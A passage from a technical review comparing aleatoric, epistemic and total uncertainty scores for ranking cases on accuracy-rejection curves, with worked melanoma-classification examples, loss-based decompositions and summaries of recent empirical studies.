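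With a single network, *M* is 1 and the average is the network's own prediction. Total and aleatoric uncertainty are then equal, so they rank patients in the same order, and their difference is zero for every image. This zero does not mean that the network had enough relevant training data. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, attribute it to training, which keeps one candidate network and discards all others that the data might also support. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to a single probabilistic predictor because such a predictor represents no uncertainty about its own probabilities. A network that gives melanoma a probability of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.673 whether its training data included thousands of similar lesions, 60% of them melanomas, or none.

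### Two patients in opposite orders

Suppose an ensemble of five models distinguishes melanoma from an ordinary mole. For patient A, all five give melanoma a probability of 0.8. For patient B, three give it 0.99 and two give it 0.01.

For A, the average is also 0.8, so the entropy of the average and the average of the entropies are both

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500,

and the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

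For B, each member's prediction is nearly certain, but three give a melanoma probability of 0.99 and two give 0.01. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.056, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.056. The average probability is (3 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.01)/5 = 0.598. Its entropy, which is the total uncertainty, is 0.674, close to the maximum. The remaining 0.618 is epistemic.

The classifier labels both lesions melanoma. If it can decline only one, it declines A when it ranks by aleatoric uncertainty (0.500 for A, 0.056 for B) and B when it ranks by total uncertainty (0.500 for A, 0.674 for B). These values don't determine which ranking gives the larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve, because that depends on which of the classifier's labels are wrong.

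Total uncertainty depends only on the average prediction, so if all five members gave a third patient a probability of 0.598, that patient's total uncertainty would be 0.674, the same as B's. Their aleatoric uncertainties would differ, at 0.674 for the third patient and 0.056 for B, but aleatoric uncertainty doesn't measure the conflict between B's members.

### The condition for a flip

Write *a* for a patient's aleatoric uncertainty and *e* for the epistemic part. Suppose A has the higher aleatoric uncertainty. Total uncertainty puts B first when *a*(B) + *e*(B) > *a*(A) + *e*(A), which rearranges to

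*e*(B) − *e*(A) > *a*(A) − *a*(B).

The pair therefore changes order when B's epistemic uncertainty exceeds A's by more than A's aleatoric uncertainty exceeds B's. For the two patients above, these differences are 0.618 and 0.444, so their order changes.

When the members are individually confident, a little disagreement can reverse the ranking. If four of the five members gave B a probability of 0.99 and one gave 0.01, B's total uncertainty would be 0.509, just above A's. In an ensemble of ten, one member at 0.01 and nine at 0.99 would not be enough, because B's total would be 0.342.

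Swapping two patients in the ranking changes the accuracy-rejection curve only if the model classified one correctly and the other incorrectly. Two rankings can therefore differ for a large share of patients and still produce nearly the same curve.

Aleatoric and total uncertainty rank patients in the same order in some cases. If the members agree about every patient, epistemic uncertainty is zero and the two scores are identical. If epistemic uncertainty is the same for every patient, adding it does not change the order. The orders also match if epistemic uncertainty never falls as aleatoric uncertainty rises, because the patient with more aleatoric uncertainty then has the larger sum. Epistemic uncertainty can even fall from one patient to the next without changing the order, as long as it falls by less than aleatoric uncertainty rises.

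Real ensembles can come close to this. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of photographs from the same collection and images of house numbers. Average epistemic uncertainty rose with aleatoric uncertainty, steeply at first and then more slowly. With such an ensemble, the rankings by aleatoric and total uncertainty will be similar overall. Individual images scatter around the average trend, however, so a small difference in epistemic uncertainty can reverse the order of two images with nearly equal aleatoric uncertainty.

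### Brier and zero-one versions

Entropy is one of several possible measures. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, use a family of measures, each derived from a loss, which is the penalty a prediction receives once the true diagnosis is known. Suppose that one of the ensemble's predictions gives the true probabilities, and each is equally likely to be that one. Total uncertainty is then the expected loss from predicting the ensemble's average. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss when the true probabilities are known before predicting, and epistemic uncertainty is the reduction in expected loss from knowing them.

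The log loss, −ln of the probability given to the true diagnosis, yields the entropy formulas. The Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, and the zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. In the table, "mean" is the average over the members, and *y* is the classifier's label, the diagnosis with the highest average probability.

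| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | *H*(*p̄*) | mean of *H*(*p*ᵐ) | mean of Σₖ *p*ᵐₖ ln(*p*ᵐₖ / *p̄*ₖ) |
| Brier | 1 − Σₖ *p̄*ₖ² | mean of 1 − Σₖ (*p*ᵐₖ)² | mean of Σₖ (*p*ᵐₖ − *p̄*ₖ)² |
| Zero-one | 1 − maxₖ *p̄*ₖ | mean of 1 − maxₖ *p*ᵐₖ | mean of maxₖ *p*ᵐₖ − *p*ᵐ(*y*) |

The two patients change places under all three:

| Loss | A, aleatoric and total | B, aleatoric | B, epistemic | B, total |
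|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.500 | 0.056 | 0.618 | 0.674 |
| Brier | 0.320 | 0.020 | 0.461 | 0.481 |
| Zero-one | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.392 | 0.402 |

The zero-one version of epistemic uncertainty measures only disagreement about the label. If two members gave melanoma a probability of 0.55 and three gave it 0.99, all five would have the same top diagnosis, so the zero-one version would be zero, while the entropy version would be 0.172.

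With two diagnoses, the three versions of total uncertainty always put patients in the same order. Let *q* be the higher of the two average probabilities. The total is *H*(*q*) under the log loss, 2*q*(1 − *q*) under the Brier loss and 1 − *q* under the zero-one loss. All three fall as *q* rises from 0.5 to 1, so a developer gets the same accuracy-rejection curve whichever formula the software uses.

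With three or more diagnoses, entropy and the zero-one formula can rank patients differently by total uncertainty. Suppose one patient has average probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first patient has less total uncertainty by entropy (0.693 against 0.950) but more by the zero-one formula, because the top probability is lower. A classifier would therefore decline these two patients in opposite orders under the two formulas. The formulas can also disagree about aleatoric uncertainty, even with two diagnoses. Suppose four ensemble members all give one patient a probability of 0.9, while for another patient two members give 1.00 and two give 0.78. The first patient has more aleatoric uncertainty by entropy (0.325 against 0.263) but less by the zero-one formula (0.10 against 0.11). A paper that reports a curve for "aleatoric uncertainty" therefore needs to name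 the formula.

### The aleatoric number is an estimate

Aleatoric uncertainty by definition depends on the true probabilities, but the formula uses the members' probabilities. If 60% of patients with lesions like B's have melanoma, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.673, twelve times the computed 0.056. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the computed number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true one, and that any epistemic uncertainty compromises it.

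A network that is too simple for its task tends to overestimate uncertainty. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trained networks of different widths on an artificial problem with known true probabilities. With 20,000 training examples, networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. Wider networks removed this excess, but more data would not have, so a developer would probably have mistaken it for aleatoric uncertainty. With 200 examples, the wide networks were overconfident.

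All the members can also be wrong together. Alamri and colleagues derive a decomposition with a third term beside average entropy and disagreement, which they call grounding: the distance between the average prediction and the true probabilities. No formula that uses only the members' outputs can compute it. Five members that all give a melanoma a probability of 0.01 have little uncertainty of either kind. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested how often this matters by building 13 datasets in which they could calculate the correct uncertainty. The estimates from most methods followed the spread of plausible answers more closely than the expected loss, and so missed the predictor's bias. (Their task was predicting numbers, not classes.)

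A network learns which images are ambiguous from labelled examples, and it has none for a disease that isn't one of its classes. De Jong and colleagues therefore expect its aleatoric estimates for images of such a disease to be arbitrary extrapolations from its training data. Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found aleatoric estimates unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

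The choice of method also affects how much of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons with three to five corners. Both an ensemble and a Laplace approximation gave the polygons higher total uncertainty, but the Laplace approximation put almost all of the increase into the epistemic part, while the ensemble raised both parts. They also tested the classifiers on nearly square rectangles, which are ambiguous and should raise aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble behaved roughly as expected, but the Laplace approximation again put most of the uncertainty into the epistemic part. A developer who declines cases by aleatoric uncertainty would therefore treat near-squares quite differently depending on which method they used.

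### How much the two parts overlap

If the formulas separated the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, a change in one kind would leave the estimate of the other unchanged. De Jong and colleagues tested this with two experiments in a February 2026 version of their paper. In the first, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. Training on less data increases epistemic uncertainty but doesn't change how ambiguous the test images are. In the second, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which adds aleatoric uncertainty and should have little effect on epistemic uncertainty. In each experiment, they used the drop in accuracy as a measure of how much the true uncertainty had grown, and correlated it with the average of each uncertainty estimate.

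The table gives their correlations when the entropy formulas are applied to ensembles of ten members. Fashion MNIST is another image collection, Wine contains chemical measurements, and the last dataset contains recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

| Dataset | Less data: epistemic (ideal 1) | Less data: aleatoric (ideal 0) | Shuffled labels: aleatoric (ideal 1) | Shuffled labels: epistemic (ideal 0) |
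|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | −0.90 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1.00 | −0.76 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Wine | 0.93 | −0.84 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Brain recordings | 0.98 | −0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Each estimate responds to both kinds of uncertainty, although it is meant to measure only one. The negative correlations mean that the aleatoric estimate was lower when the ensemble had less data, even though the test images were no clearer. The overlap was worst for the brain recordings, a small and noisy dataset that probably resembles many clinical datasets more than the photographs do.

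No other method did well on all four counts. De Jong and colleagues combined the deviations from the ideal values into one error score, where 0 is perfect separation. Across the four datasets, the score averaged 0.36 for Flipout, 0.43 for ensembles and 0.46 for both dropout and DropConnect. The ranking of methods is not settled, because in Valdenegro-Toro's earlier tests ensembles separated the parts best and Flipout produced no epistemic uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues also tried splitting the uncertainty differently, with a network that outputs an average and a variance for each raw score. This split did worse with every method. When they shuffled labels, its epistemic estimate rose with the true aleatoric uncertainty, with average correlations between 0.91 and 0.99.

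The results were partly better on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For an ensemble of three networks, the epistemic estimate barely responded to shuffled labels (absolute correlation 0.015), but the aleatoric estimate still depended on the amount of data (0.947). That dependence is the more serious problem for anyone who declines cases by aleatoric uncertainty alone.

The separation got worse when De Jong and colleagues started with networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10. The epistemic estimates were very small, and the two unwanted correlations were 0.985 and 0.904. Many medical classifiers also start from pretrained networks, because labelled medical images are scarce. If all the members of an ensemble start from the same weights, they may disagree little, and aleatoric and total uncertainty will then rank patients in nearly the same order.

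Researchers disagree about what counts as evidence of overlap. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found the two estimates highly correlated across images and concluded that they were not separate. De Jong and colleagues report that the correlations were at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on ImageNet, but argue that the conclusion does not follow. If a dataset contains many blurred pictures of rare conditions, many images have both kinds of uncertainty, and correct estimates of the two must correlate. Their own experiments avoid this problem by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time, but measure averages over a whole test set. They concede that good separation on average does not guarantee good separation for single images, which an accuracy-rejection curve ranks.

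### The objection to the additive split

Wimmer and colleagues object to the formulas themselves. Suppose an ensemble has learned nothing about a patient, and its members' probabilities of melanoma are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The aleatoric uncertainty is then 0.500 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.193, although one might expect the latter to be at its maximum. An aleatoric ranking would put this patient level with patient A, about whom all members agree. Patient B's epistemic uncertainty is 0.618, about three times as high as this patient's, even though B's members have narrowed the answer down to two possibilities. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions more than it measures ignorance.

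They also object that the epistemic part depends on where the predictions lie as well as on how far apart they are. Two members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.020, while two that predict 0.79 and 0.99, which are the same distance apart, have 0.062.

The third objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, good measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero for the aleatoric part, even when the disease is truly ambiguous. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this difference could at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

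Total uncertainty is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts and cannot exceed ln *K*, so high aleatoric uncertainty leaves little room for epistemic uncertainty. With two diagnoses, a patient whose aleatoric uncertainty is 0.500 can have at most 0.193 of epistemic uncertainty, however different the patient is from the training data. De Jong and colleagues showed this effect using artificial data whose two classes overlapped more and more towards the right. The epistemic estimate rose to the left of the training data, as it should, but not to the right.

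Wimmer and colleagues increased the training data from 1% to 100% and expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value, but it started high and fell in three of four cases. De Jong and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The length of training may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more rounds when they had less data. When they did not do so on a toy dataset, the small training sets produced simpler boundaries and higher aleatoric estimates. Whether it rose or fell, the estimate changed with the amount of data, although the true value could not have.

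One reply to the objections is to change the formula. Sale and colleagues propose measuring the variance of each diagnosis's probability separately and adding the results, which gives the same numbers as the Brier row of the table. This answers the second complaint, because the pair at 0.4 and 0.6 and the pair at 0.79 and 0.99 both have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.02. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts these measures on the grounds that they avoid the violations Wimmer and colleagues found, including the one about complete ignorance. But the variance measures still violate that requirement, since epistemic uncertainty is 0.167 for members spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 0.461 for patient B. Sale and colleagues note that the requirement is controversial.

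Alamri and colleagues defend the entropy formulas as consequences of the log loss. In their view, someone who wants a measure that ignores where the predictions lie should choose a squared loss instead. The log loss penalises differences near 0 and 1 more heavily, which may suit a clinic if the difference between a 1% and a 10% risk of melanoma matters more than the difference between 45% and 54%. They also accept that disagreement is large when the members lie far from their average, and do not regard this as a fault. But they avoid calling the disagreement "epistemic", because the formula does not involve learning or additional data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) similarly argues that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove in the long run, and that this estimate can be far off.

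One of the original objections seems to be mistaken. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information can fail to grow when predictions spread out around an unchanged average, but the two sets of predictions in their example have different averages, 0.70 and 0.50. Hofman and colleagues prove that the epistemic part never falls when predictions spread out and their average stays the same.

These disputes affect rankings by aleatoric uncertainty more than rankings by total uncertainty. A developer can compute total uncertainty from the average prediction alone, without deciding how to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Ranking by aleatoric uncertainty depends on that separation for every patient, and most of all for patients like B, for whom the members make confident but contradictory predictions.

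## Which ranking should the curve favour when every case is familiar?

When every case is familiar, ranking by total uncertainty should give a larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve than ranking by aleatoric uncertainty, provided that the ensemble is more likely to be wrong when its members disagree more. Hofman and colleagues argue that the expected area is largest when the classifier retains cases in order of their true chance of error, lowest first, and that total uncertainty is the ensemble's estimate of that chance.

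### The order that maximises the expected area

The area under the curve equals one minus the rank weights of the errors. Put the most certain case at rank 1, and let *r*ⱼ be the true probability that the label at rank *j* is wrong. Then

expected area = 1 − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ.

The weights fall from each rank to the next, by *w*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ₊₁ = 1/(*nj*). Now take any order in which some case has a higher chance of error than the case just below it. Swapping the two raises the expected area by

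(*w*ⱼ − *w*ⱼ₊₁)(*r*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ₊₁) = (*r*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ₊₁)/(*nj*).

Repeating such swaps eventually puts the cases in order from the lowest chance of error to the highest. Since every other order can reach this one by swaps that only raise the area, no order has a higher expected area. (The formula printed in the paper sorts cases from most to least uncertain but averages over the first ones, which would be the uncertain ones. The proof needs the order used here.)

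The proof requires only that the weights decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The AUGRC's weights decrease linearly, so the same order is best for it too. This order is also best at each rejection rate, because a classifier that must retain *k* cases makes the fewest errors on average by retaining the *k* with the lowest chance of error. A hospital with a fixed review capacity therefore wants the same ranking as a developer who wants the largest area under the curve.

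### Total uncertainty as an estimate of the chance of error

Nobody knows the true chance of error for a patient, but an ensemble can estimate it. If member *m* had the true probabilities, the classifier's label *y* would be wrong with probability 1 − *p*ᵐ(*y*). If each member is equally likely to be the one with the true probabilities, the chance of error is the average of these values:

(1/*M*) Σₘ (1 − *p*ᵐ(*y*)) = 1 − *p̄*(*y*) = 1 − maxₖ *p̄*ₖ.

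This is the zero-one version of total uncertainty: one minus the top averaged probability.

The zero-one version of aleatoric uncertainty instead averages 1 − maxₖ *p*ᵐₖ over the members. This is the error rate of someone who knows which member is right and gives that member's top diagnosis. The classifier gives the same label whichever member is right. For patient B, where three members give melanoma a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01, the informed person would err 1% of the time and the classifier 40.2% of the time.

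The match with accuracy depends on using the zero-one version of total uncertainty. A developer who plots log loss on the retained cases instead of accuracy should rank by the entropy of the average prediction, and one who plots Brier loss should use the Brier version. The choice matters when there are three or more diagnoses. In the earlier example of two patients with top average probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, ranking by entropy rejects the second patient first, although by the ensemble's estimate the first is more likely to be mislabelled.

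### What a curve for aleatoric uncertainty tests

Researchers often draw separate accuracy-rejection curves for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to judge how good each estimate is. Hofman and colleagues call this "somewhat questionable" because it tests each score on a task it was not designed for. Their examples include the label-wise paper by Sale and colleagues, which they co-wrote.

Even a perfect aleatoric score can do badly on the curve. Suppose 99% of patients with lesions like B's have an ordinary mole, so the label "melanoma" is nearly always wrong. The true aleatoric uncertainty is tiny, since someone who knew the probabilities would answer "mole" and be wrong 1% of the time. A perfect aleatoric score would therefore rank this lesion among the most certain cases, where an error reduces the area most. A small area for aleatoric uncertainty shows that the score is poor at finding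 this classifier's errors, but it could still accurately measure how ambiguous the images are.

Some recent work ranks cases by total uncertainty. For example, the benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses it to decide which ImageNet photographs to reject.

### When disagreement is noise

The argument for total uncertainty depends on the ensemble's probabilities being reliable. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a poor approximation of what the training data support will make the ranking less accurate. The scores don't need to be exact, though, because only their order matters.

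Disagreement among the members can reverse the result if it has little to do with the truth. Imagine a large test set in which half the lesions resemble patient A, for whom all five members give melanoma a probability of 0.8, and half resemble patient B. Suppose 0.8 is the true probability for A, so that 20% of the predicted labels in that half are wrong. For each lesion like B, suppose the true probability is either 0.99, as three members predict, or 0.01, as the other two predict. The ensemble's average gives the two a 40% chance of being right, but they may be right less often because they trained badly.

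| How often the two members at 0.01 are right | Share of B's labels that are wrong | Area, ranked by total uncertainty | Area, ranked by aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.402 | 0.769 | 0.629 |
| about 19% | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| never | 0.010 | 0.829 | 0.961 |

Ranking by total uncertainty always rejects the B lesions first, while ranking by aleatoric uncertainty always starts with the A lesions. The two rankings perform equally well when the minority is right about 19% of the time, roughly half as often as the averaged prediction implies. Below that rate, aleatoric uncertainty gives the better ranking because it excludes disagreement that was mostly noise.

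Aleatoric uncertainty can also do better by chance in a small test set, because the theorem concerns the expected area. If the test set has one patient like A and one like B, and the ensemble's probabilities are exactly right, the order of the two matters only when one label is right and the other is wrong. In 27% of those cases, A's label is the wrong one, and the aleatoric order gives the larger area.

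### Accepting a known coin-flip

The best ranking for the curve may not suit every reason for declining a case. Franc and Paplham derive three optimal rules, each from a different assumption about what is known and the penalty for a mistake. In the table, ε and δ are the penalties for declining, and the last column gives each score for the zero-one loss.

| Rule | Declines a case when | Score |
|---|---|---|
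| Aleatoric | the true risk of the ideal classifier exceeds ε | 1 − the highest true probability |
| Bayesian | total uncertainty exceeds ε | 1 − maxₖ *p̄*ₖ |
| Epistemic | expected regret exceeds δ | mean of maxₖ *p*ᵐₖ, minus maxₖ *p̄*ₖ |

Rejecting cases by their aleatoric uncertainty is Chow's rule. Chow's proof assumes that the class probabilities are known, so it does not justify ranking cases by the aleatoric estimate of an ensemble whose members disagree.

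The epistemic rule penalises the classifier only for its regret, which is its loss minus the ideal classifier's loss. If every member correctly gives melanoma and mole a probability of 0.5 each, the regret is zero, and the rule accepts the case for any positive δ.

An accuracy-rejection curve penalises ranking by regret because it counts every error, including those that no classifier could have avoided. Suppose 10% of a large test set consists of cases known to have a 50% chance of error, with zero regret. The other 90% are clear cases with a 2% chance of error and a regret of 0.01. Ranking by regret declines the 50% cases last, so accuracy falls to 50% as the rejection rate reaches 90%. The area under the curve is 0.822, even though the regret score has ranked the cases as intended. Declining cases at random gives an expected area of 0.932, and ranking by total uncertainty gives 0.978.

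The rule a hospital should prefer depends partly on what happens to declined cases. If a second reader will see only the same ambiguous image, referring a case with near-even odds gains little, and declining cases by regret is sensible. If the referral leads to a biopsy, the biopsy can settle such cases, and total uncertainty is the better guide.

Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated data, fitting a cubic curve to noisy points. They measured the average regret on the retained cases over all coverages, and repeated the experiment 3,000 times at each training-set size. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every size. With few training points, total uncertainty did almost as well because most of it was epistemic. With more data, total uncertainty became mostly aleatoric, and its results converged with those of aleatoric uncertainty alone. The simulation drew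 the true curves from the distribution the model assumed, and the model was given the true noise level, so its uncertainty estimates were as reliable as the theory requires.

A developer may want to limit both the error rate and the regret on retained cases. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the selector with the highest coverage within both limits ranks cases by

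(1 − λ) × true aleatoric uncertainty + λ × true regret,

with λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ this gives the same order as total uncertainty, and at λ = 1 it is regret alone. Aleatoric uncertainty alone would require λ = 0, which is outside the range. So no choice of the two limits calls for an aleatoric ranking, unless it happens to put the cases in the same order as one of these combinations.

Paplhám and colleagues measured how far the two goals differ in practice. This requires the true probabilities, which ordinary datasets do not provide, so they used images that many people had labelled and treated the shares of votes as the truth. One collection, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs. They ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well their epistemic scores kept the log loss low on retained cases, and again by how well they kept regret low. The two rankings had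 a correlation of 0.96. On these photographs, regret made up 69% of the true risk, and ranking the images by regret gave almost the same order as ranking them by true risk (correlation 0.99).

The rankings of methods under the two goals differed more when the networks learned from the vote shares instead of from one label per image, which left less regret to find. On Treeversity#6, a collection of plant photographs, regret made up only 23% of the risk, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25. Even here, where good separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have helped most, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates typically came only 9% closer to the optimal tradeoffs than its best single estimate. On most of the other datasets, the true risk and the regret ordered the images too similarly to test whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty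 helps.

### Comparisons on non-medical data

Hofman and colleagues tested their result with random forests of 20 decision trees each on two datasets. The task in Covertype is to predict the type of forest on a piece of land from map data, and the task in Poker Hand is to name a five-card hand. The researchers trained on 70% of the data and ranked 10,000 of the remaining cases by each score, in three runs. They reported areas under the error curve, which the table converts to AU-ARC, so higher is better.

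| Score | Covertype: entropy | Covertype: Brier | Covertype: zero-one | Poker Hand: entropy | Poker Hand: Brier | Poker Hand: zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.766 | 0.783 | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Aleatoric | 0.757 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Epistemic | 0.724 | 0.734 | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.772 | 0.807 |

The zero-one version of total uncertainty did best on both datasets, as the theorem predicts. On Covertype, the choice of formula mattered more than the choice between total and aleatoric uncertainty. Switching from entropy to the zero-one version raised the area under the curve for total uncertainty by 0.030. The gap between total and aleatoric uncertainty was only 0.009 with entropy and 0.021 with the zero-one version. Total uncertainty measured by entropy did worse than aleatoric uncertainty measured by the zero-one version, so a developer who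 compared only those two curves would wrongly conclude that aleatoric uncertainty is the better choice.

Aleatoric uncertainty trailed total uncertainty by a much wider margin on Poker Hand, where it also did worse than epistemic uncertainty. This is probably because the five cards fully determine the name of the hand, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Every error comes from something the forest failed to learn, and disagreement among the trees gives information about that. Few medical images determine a diagnosis this completely, so the gap may well be smaller on a medical dataset.

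*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) compares total uncertainty with its epistemic part on photographs. It introduces a lightweight ensemble built from one pretrained network. The members share most of their weights and differ mainly in how strongly each one scales certain directions in the weight matrices. The paper compares this ensemble with an ordinary one, each with four members, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100. It ranks the images once by top averaged probability and once by mutual information.

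| Ensemble and score | Accuracy, none rejected | 10% rejected | 20% rejected | 30% rejected | AU-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, top probability | 85.1% | 90.3% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 0.972 |
| Ordinary, mutual information | 85.1% | 89.0% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 0.966 |
| Singular value, top probability | 85.8% | 90.6% | 94.4% | 96.9% | 0.972 |
| Singular value, mutual information | 85.8% | 89.4% | 92.6% | 95.1% | 0.965 |

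The areas differ by less than 0.01, but the difference is easier to see in the number of errors. When the ordinary ensemble rejected 30% of the images, ranking by top probability left about 200 errors and ranking by mutual information left about 320. Turkoglu and colleagues explain that errors on familiar images have both aleatoric and epistemic causes, and mutual information reflects only the epistemic ones. Their numbers come from a single run.

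They did not rank by aleatoric uncertainty, but their averages suggest how that ranking would have compared with ranking by total uncertainty. In the singular value ensemble, mutual information (the epistemic part) averaged 0.007 on these images, against a total entropy of 0.578, so total and aleatoric entropy would have ranked most of the images in the same order. In the ordinary ensemble, the epistemic part was about a quarter of the total, so the two orders could have differed much more.

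*When should we trust the annotation?* compares all three scores for ranking attempts to identify a molecule from its mass spectrum. With an ensemble of five networks, the normalised AURC (0 for an ideal ranking, 1 for a random one) was 0.347 for total uncertainty, 0.364 for aleatoric and 0.438 for epistemic. Dropout and a Laplace approximation gave the same order, but total uncertainty led aleatoric by only 0.004 and 0.002 respectively. The test is harder than the theorem assumes, because the test molecules differ in structure from all those in training and the ensemble's first choice was right only 13% of the time. That may be why entropy also did slightly better than the top candidate's probability (0.366), although by the zero-one argument that probability should give the better ranking.

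The largest gains for total uncertainty come from language models. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) gave ten tasks, mostly question answering, to five models of similar size from different developers. They measured aleatoric uncertainty by how much ten answers from one model differed in meaning. For total uncertainty, they compared that model's answers with two from each of the five models, so both scores used ten answers. They took the difference between the two scores as epistemic uncertainty. A larger language model judged which answers were correct.

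Averaged over the models, total uncertainty had the larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve on all ten tasks. Its advantage was less consistent at the low rejection rates a busy service might choose, as four of the tasks show. In each pair, the first number is for aleatoric uncertainty and the second for total.

| Task | AU-ARC | Accuracy, 10% rejected | Accuracy, 20% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
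| HotpotQA (questions that combine several documents) | 0.696 / 0.794 | 64.9% / 66.9% | 66.2% / 69.2% |
| NQ-open (questions from real users) | 0.612 / 0.677 | 53.8% / 53.1% | 57.2% / 57.5% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.609 / 0.665 | 54.0% / 53.3% | 54.8% / 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.780 / 0.805 | 74.4% / 74.2% | 75.0% / 73.0% |

Aleatoric uncertainty gave higher accuracy than total uncertainty on four of the ten tasks when the models rejected 10% of questions, and on two when they rejected 20%. Confident errors probably explain why these results differ from those for the area under the curve. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, the wrong ones had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than the right ones. An aleatoric ranking leaves such errors at the top, where they reduce the area most, while total uncertainty moves them down. Moving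 them down has little effect on accuracy at a 10% rejection rate unless they fall into the rejected tenth.

Hamidieh and colleagues also found two sources of noise that can remove the advantage of total uncertainty. On a summarisation task, many different summaries were acceptable, so the models disagreed often even when the answer was right. Across the datasets, the epistemic score was better at finding errors where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (correlation 0.72), and worse where each model succeeded on different questions (−0.72). A medical classifier avoids the first source of noise if it chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses, but the second can still affect it if different ensemble members are reliable on different diseases.

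## What does the curve measure once unfamiliar inputs are mixed in?

An evaluator who adds unfamiliar inputs to a test set must decide which of the classifier's labels for them count as errors. Every label is wrong for a disease that isn't on the classifier's list, but a label can be right for a listed disease imaged with a new scanner.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* calls the unlisted disease a new-class shift and the new scanner a covariate shift. It also distinguishes failure labels, which record whether the classifier got a test case wrong, from outlier labels, which record whether the case came from a different distribution. An image of an unlisted disease is both a failure and an outlier, but a correctly diagnosed image from a new scanner is only an outlier.

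### Two ways to mark the same cases

Suppose a classifier is tested on 80 familiar cases, of which it mislabels 8, and 20 images from a new scanner, of which it mislabels 7. The new images all show diseases on its label list. With a score that detects unfamiliar images, the classifier declines the 20 new-scanner images first and the rest in random order. With a score that detects errors, it declines the 15 mislabelled cases first.

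| Cases declined first | Area if only wrong labels are errors | Area if every new-scanner image is an error |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 new-scanner images | 0.895 | 0.881 |
| The 15 mislabelled cases | 0.988 | 0.837 |

The patients, labels and rankings are the same in both columns, but the better score changes.

If only wrong labels count as errors, declining unfamiliar images raises the area only when the classifier is less accurate on them than on familiar ones. If it labelled 18 of the 20 correctly, or 90%, as for the familiar images, declining them first would do no better than random rejection. If it labelled all 20 correctly, the area would be 0.902, below the 0.920 for random rejection, because the first 20 cases declined would all have been labelled correctly.

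*A Call to Reflect* argues for the failure label. The stated purpose of most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs is to prevent classifier failures, but the experiments test whether a score can detect a change of distribution. For covariate shifts, the outlier label is also subjective, because nobody can say exactly how much variation still belongs to the training distribution. Cao and colleagues argue for withholding any diagnosis outside a system's validated expertise, which supports the outlier label. A hospital with that policy needs to know how many unvalidated images got through, and accuracy on the retained cases doesn't give that number.

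### One hundred cases, twenty with an unseen disease

If the 20 new-scanner images are replaced with images of 20 patients who have a disease missing from the list, the classifier mislabels all 20. It also mislabels 8 of the 80 familiar images, so its accuracy without rejection is 0.72. The ideal area is 0.72 × (1 − ln 0.72) = 0.957.

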